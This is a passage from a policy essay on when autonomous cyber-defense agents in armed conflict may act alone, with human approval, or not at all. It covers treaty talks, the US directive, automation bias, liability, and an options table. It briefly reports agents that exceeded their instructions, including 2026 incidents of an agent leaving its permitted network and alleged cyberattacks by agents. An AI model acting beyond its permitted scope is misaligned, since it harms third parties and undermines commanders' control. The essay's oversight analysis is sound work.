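The Red Cross made more specific recommendations in 2021. States should ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area with no civilians present. People should supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. A rented virtual machine is military only because of how the enemy uses it, so an agent that carried out option C on its own would exceed the limit on targets. But these recommendations concern weapons that apply force, and it is debatable whether deleting files is force.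 *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), an ICRC working paper for governments, states that cyber operations often harm civilians, sometimes unintentionally.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, lately in an expert group that decides by consensus. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Early proposals would have required "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The group has since moved toward "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which can vary with the weapon and the situation. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate from its draft text.

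Other states want much less. In 2022 China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that meet several conditions, including being lethal, indiscriminate and impossible to stop. An agent that deletes files would fall well outside such a ban. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The expert group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The talks would help only a little with cyber agents. The expert group and participants in the UN's separate cybersecurity talks have acknowledged that their subjects overlap, but neither group has examined autonomous cyber agents in depth.

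Companies that supply AI models may also try to set limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use," and in February and March 2026 it took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took the dispute as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. A supplier's terms are a poor substitute for ROE because the supplier doesn't know the mission and the Pentagon can buy another model.

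### The US directive's exclusion of cyber capabilities

The 2023 directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." The 2012 version had a similar exclusion. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. No updated directive seems to be public, so the latest available text is still the 2023 version, which contains the exclusion.

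The update could change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, proposes treating the chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this view, it would be harder to argue that software that finds and disables a server isn't a weapon system.

Other rules govern US cyber agents in the meantime. Approval of response actions depends on coordinated military orders, ROE and the president's classified delegation of authority. Since July 15, 2026, the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) has also required tests of tools for attacking and exploiting networks, including any code with AI decision logic that causes an attack effect. Under its instruction, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), testers consider about 25 characteristics,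 such as collateral damage, potential for misuse and how easily somebody else could take the tool over. They must also document the conditions in which a tool would fail.

In an emergency, a combatant commander may waive some but not all of these tests. The skipped tests must be completed later, and any unintended consequences must be reported. For tools used under US Cyber Command's authority, its commander decides whether to grant the waiver, and the request may be for unlimited time.

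The instruction probably doesn't cover an agent that can only isolate the brigade's own computers, but it covers one that can carry out options C or D. An unmodified public language model would be exempt by itself, but the code that lets it delete files on other people's machines would not be. The instruction concerns testing and does not settle whether a person must approve each use.

Removing the directive's cyber exclusion might change less than expected. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts those that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, and option C might qualify. The main benefit would be requiring developers to design for appropriate human judgment, which the directive requires even for weapons exempt from approval.

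### The judgment argument

The usual legal argument for keeping people in charge of attacks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The law assigns certain value judgments, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, to the people who plan or decide on an attack.
2. Agents can't make those judgments.
3. People must therefore make them.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives most of the duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack." It also requires that an unlawful attack be cancelled or suspended, but doesn't specify who must do this. An agent that calls off option C because the rented machine has a new customer can therefore carry out this duty for the commander. The duties to verify targets and weigh harm also apply to attacks, so they are no reason to have a person approve option A, which is not an attack under any interpretation.

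The claim that agents can't make these judgments is weaker. It was plainly true of software that followed fixed instructions, but a current language model can write a reasoned assessment of whether harm is excessive, and the best model Li and colleagues tested usually complied with the law. Later models will probably do better. Because officers disagree with each other about these judgments, it will be hard to prove that a model with a defensible answer has failed to judge.

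Defenders of the argument can reply that an agent lacks the authority to judge, however competent it becomes. An excellent officer from another country's army may be able to weigh the harm from shutting down a server, but that officer can't decide for the brigade. Governments give this authority to people who can explain their decisions and be punished for them.

The argument also proves less, because it requires a person to make the judgment but allows them to do so before the moment of action. The people who fire an artillery shell make the decision, even if it lands 40 seconds later. A commander could likewise examine the rented machine, judge that deleting the attacker's tools would harm nobody else, and tell the agent to delete them if a particular control program restarts within half an hour. The agent would then apply the commander's judgment rather than make its own.

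Commanders can judge a case in advance only if they know enough about it. When the staff wrote rule 131 B, nobody knew about the rented machine, the neutral state or the 60 other customers, so nobody could have judged the harm to them. Some lawyers therefore want real-time human control whenever a defensive agent attacks without a prior plan. They would do without it only in narrow circumstances, such as when the target is validated and has no links to civilian systems, the environment doesn't change, and the agent is predictable and stops when in doubt. Few networks are that isolated, though Stuxnet might have come close to meeting these conditions because its trigger was narrow.

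The judgment argument therefore counts against letting an agent decide how much civilian harm is acceptable in an attack, but not against letting it act on a commander's earlier decision about the same target and harm.

### When an advance judgment goes stale

An advance judgment goes stale when something it depended on changes:

- **The target.** The hosting company rents the machine to somebody else.
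- **The harm.** A clinic moves its appointment system onto the server.
- **The advantage.** The malware finds another server, so deleting the tools no longer stops it.
- **The number of uses.** The commander accepted the risk of one deletion, and the agent is about to make its fiftieth.
- **The agent.** An update has changed how it recognizes a target.

Staffs could easily overlook the number of uses and the agent's update, because nothing in the outside world has changed.

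Suppose machines like the rented one change hands at random, on average every 10 hours. The chance that a machine has changed hands within *t* hours of the commander's judgment is 1 − e^(−t/10), or about 10% after one hour, 45% after six and 91% after a day. To keep the chance below 5%, the judgment would have to expire after about 31 minutes. A six-hour release of rule 131 B might be reasonable as a general permission, but six hours would be far too long for a judgment about one machine.

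Checking for the enemy's control program just before acting would remove most of this risk, but it wouldn't show whether the brigade still needs the computers the agent is trying to save. The expiry time should therefore depend on how quickly the information the agent can't check for itself goes out of date.

Human approval can also rest on outdated facts. If approval takes 20 minutes and the commander relies on facts from the original request, there is a 3% chance that the machine has changed hands by then. The agent should therefore repeat its checks even when a person has just approved the action.

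### The speed argument

People who want agents to act alone usually argue from speed:

1. Attacks spread faster than people can approve responses.
2. A late response fails to protect the network.
3. Agents must therefore respond without approval.

Attacks are getting faster. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe how AI systems are beginning to interact at machine speed, often with limited human oversight. They cite tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network intrusion. The same model struggled against a hardened network with active defenders, so a fast attacker doesn't always win.

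In the supply network case, waiting 20 minutes means losing 200 computers, which is a strong reason to let the agent take option A on its own. Option A doesn't depend on who sent the malware, whether the server is a lawful target or which country it is in. If the agent isolates a healthy computer by mistake, somebody can reconnect it.

Once the agent has taken A, however, the malware would reach fewer than 200 more computers while the agent waits for approval of anything else. Suppose the agent misses four of the 40 infected machines and the spread slows in proportion, from 10 computers a minute to one. In 20 minutes the malware would reach about 20 more computers, and the agent could isolate most of those as it found them. C could therefore save at most about 20 computers during the wait, and probably far fewer.

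C wouldn't repair the damage either. It would remove the attacker's tools from the rented machine abroad, but somebody would still have to clean the malware off the brigade's own computers. Malware that can spread without further commands would keep spreading.

Two parts of the speed argument for C still hold. First, the attacker might move to another server within 20 minutes, and the brigade would lose its chance to delete the tools. That loss matters, but disrupting an attacker is less urgent than protecting the network. Second, in some emergencies no action inside the network works. If malware has taken over the gates of a dam, for example, people could die during the wait. The government should prepare for such cases by deciding in advance which outside systems an agent may act on, because it can't expect a sound judgment in the last 30 seconds.

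Acting quickly helps even less with option D, which would be useful only if the agent couldn't get into the rented machine. By then the agent would already have isolated the infected computers, so a person would have time to find out who the 60 other customers are.

The US directive has a narrow exemption for physical weapons that reflects a similar argument. Some operator-supervised weapons can skip senior review, but only if they target materiel and locally defend an installation or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks." Option A is like shooting down an incoming missile, while Option C is more like firing back at the launcher, which the exemption doesn't cover.

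### When approval is only nominal

If a commander must approve option C, the approval should involve more than pressing a button. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and people decided to fire. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, lacked some of their communications equipment and had trained to trust the system.

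Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. If 18 of the 20 minutes pass before the commander opens the request, the commander has two minutes left to decide. Headquarters can often shorten the wait without cutting the time for deciding, for example by giving a duty officer the authority to decide.

A commander who must approve an agent's action needs enough information to judge it. A request such as "hostile server, 97% confidence, approve?" gives the commander only the agent's conclusion to assess. The request should also include the evidence, the milder options, the people who might be harmed and the facts the agent couldn't establish. The commander also needs at least one source that doesn't depend on the agent, such as the hosting company's records. Otherwise, if someone has fooled the agent, the commander will see the same false information.

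A heavy workload can reduce even a careful officer's approval to a formality. An officer who needs five minutes to examine a request can handle 12 an hour. If 20 agents each send two an hour, the officer must either decide each one in 90 seconds or leave 28 of the 40 unanswered. Army Cyber Command currently keeps a human in the loop for all work, and it will face this problem as its agents multiply.

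People also tend to defer to automated advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a flight simulator, some with a highly reliable computer aid. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

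Experts also accept wrong suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with about 82% and 45% for very experienced ones. If 100 of an agent's requests were wrong and officers performed like these radiologists, very experienced officers would stop about 45 of them and inexperienced officers about 20. Approving attacks on servers is a different task, so these numbers are only suggestive, but they indicate that human approval can catch many errors and still let most of them through.

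As an agent makes fewer mistakes, the people reviewing its requests can become worse at catching them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. An officer who has approved 99 sound requests may likewise pay little attention to the hundredth.

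Training helps, though a little may not be enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew the least about AI were somewhat averse to it, those who knew a little were especially prone to defer to it, and those who knew the most relied on it more sensibly.

A headquarters can test whether its officers really review requests before approving them by planting wrong requests in exercises and counting how many they reject. Officers would also see errors more often, which might keep them alert. The headquarters could have officers record their own assessment before they see the agent's recommendation. Most importantly, it can require approval less often. Letting the agent isolate infected computers without approval would save officers' attention for requests to delete files in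 another country.

### Who answers for an unlawful act

Suppose the agent carries out option D and shuts down a server that hosts a clinic's records, and a patient dies. If the operation was unlawful, the state whose army used the agent is responsible, as it would be if a soldier had shut the server down. The state must stop the violation and make reparation, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

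A commander who orders an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm commits a war crime, whether the weapon is a rifle or an agent. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something nobody intended. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the doctrine can apply to war crimes committed with autonomous cyber weapons.

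Extending the doctrine of command responsibility to agents has some merit, because a commander can control an agent more closely than any soldier, by reading its rules, removing commands from its list and switching it off. But the doctrine was made for human subordinates who commit crimes, whereas software has no criminal intent and a commander cannot punish it. If a court refused to extend the doctrine, prosecutors would have to rely on what the commander personally did, such as deploying the agent despite bad test results.

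Surprise at what an agent did is becoming a weaker excuse for the harm it caused. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict a particular agent's exact actions. Their argument is about civil liability, and criminal courts demand more. Still, a commander who knew about the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody had imagined an agent leaving its permitted network.

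Accountability alone does not justify requiring a person to approve each action. If an action causes harm, the officer who approved it is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. But if the officer had 90 seconds and no independent evidence, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed that job. A commander who signed an order in advance, after proper study, would be at least as clearly responsible as an officer who approved an action in a hurry.

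Developers rarely face criminal liability for a mistake in their code, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Civil liability is more likely. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Suppliers of military equipment have more protection in the United States. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor generally avoids liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. A developer that hid test results showing a high rate of forbidden actions would probably lose this defense.

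### Assigning the four options

For the supply network during the war, the agent should be allowed to take A on its own, up to a set number of computers. It could also filter the attacker's messages out of the hospital's traffic, but a full block (B) should require the brigade commander's approval. C should require the joint force commander's approval, after the government has decided whether the neutral state has failed to stop the misuse. The ROE should prohibit D. Other governments could reasonably choose differently, and the table gives the best reason for each assignment.

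| Option | Agent alone | Human approval | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Isolate its own infected computers | Every minute of delay costs 10 computers, and somebody can reconnect a healthy one | Isolating very many computers could stop the brigade's supplies as surely as the malware | Some computers may be too important to disconnect, such as one that tracks blood supplies |
| **B.** Block all traffic from the hospital | A block of a few minutes would protect the brigade until a commander answers | The traffic may include an evacuation request, and a person can telephone the hospital first | The hospital has special protection and may have no other way to reach the brigade |
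| **C.** Delete the attacker's tools | A commander has recently judged this machine, and the agent has confirmed that the control program is still there | Attribution, neutrality and military advantage depend on facts from outside the network | The neutral state hasn't had a chance to act, and the hosting company could suspend the account |
| **D.** Shut down the shared server | Lives are at immediate risk, nothing milder works, and a commander has approved this exact step in advance | Somebody has to find out who the 60 customers are and weigh the harm to them | C or a suspended account would stop the same commands with much less harm |
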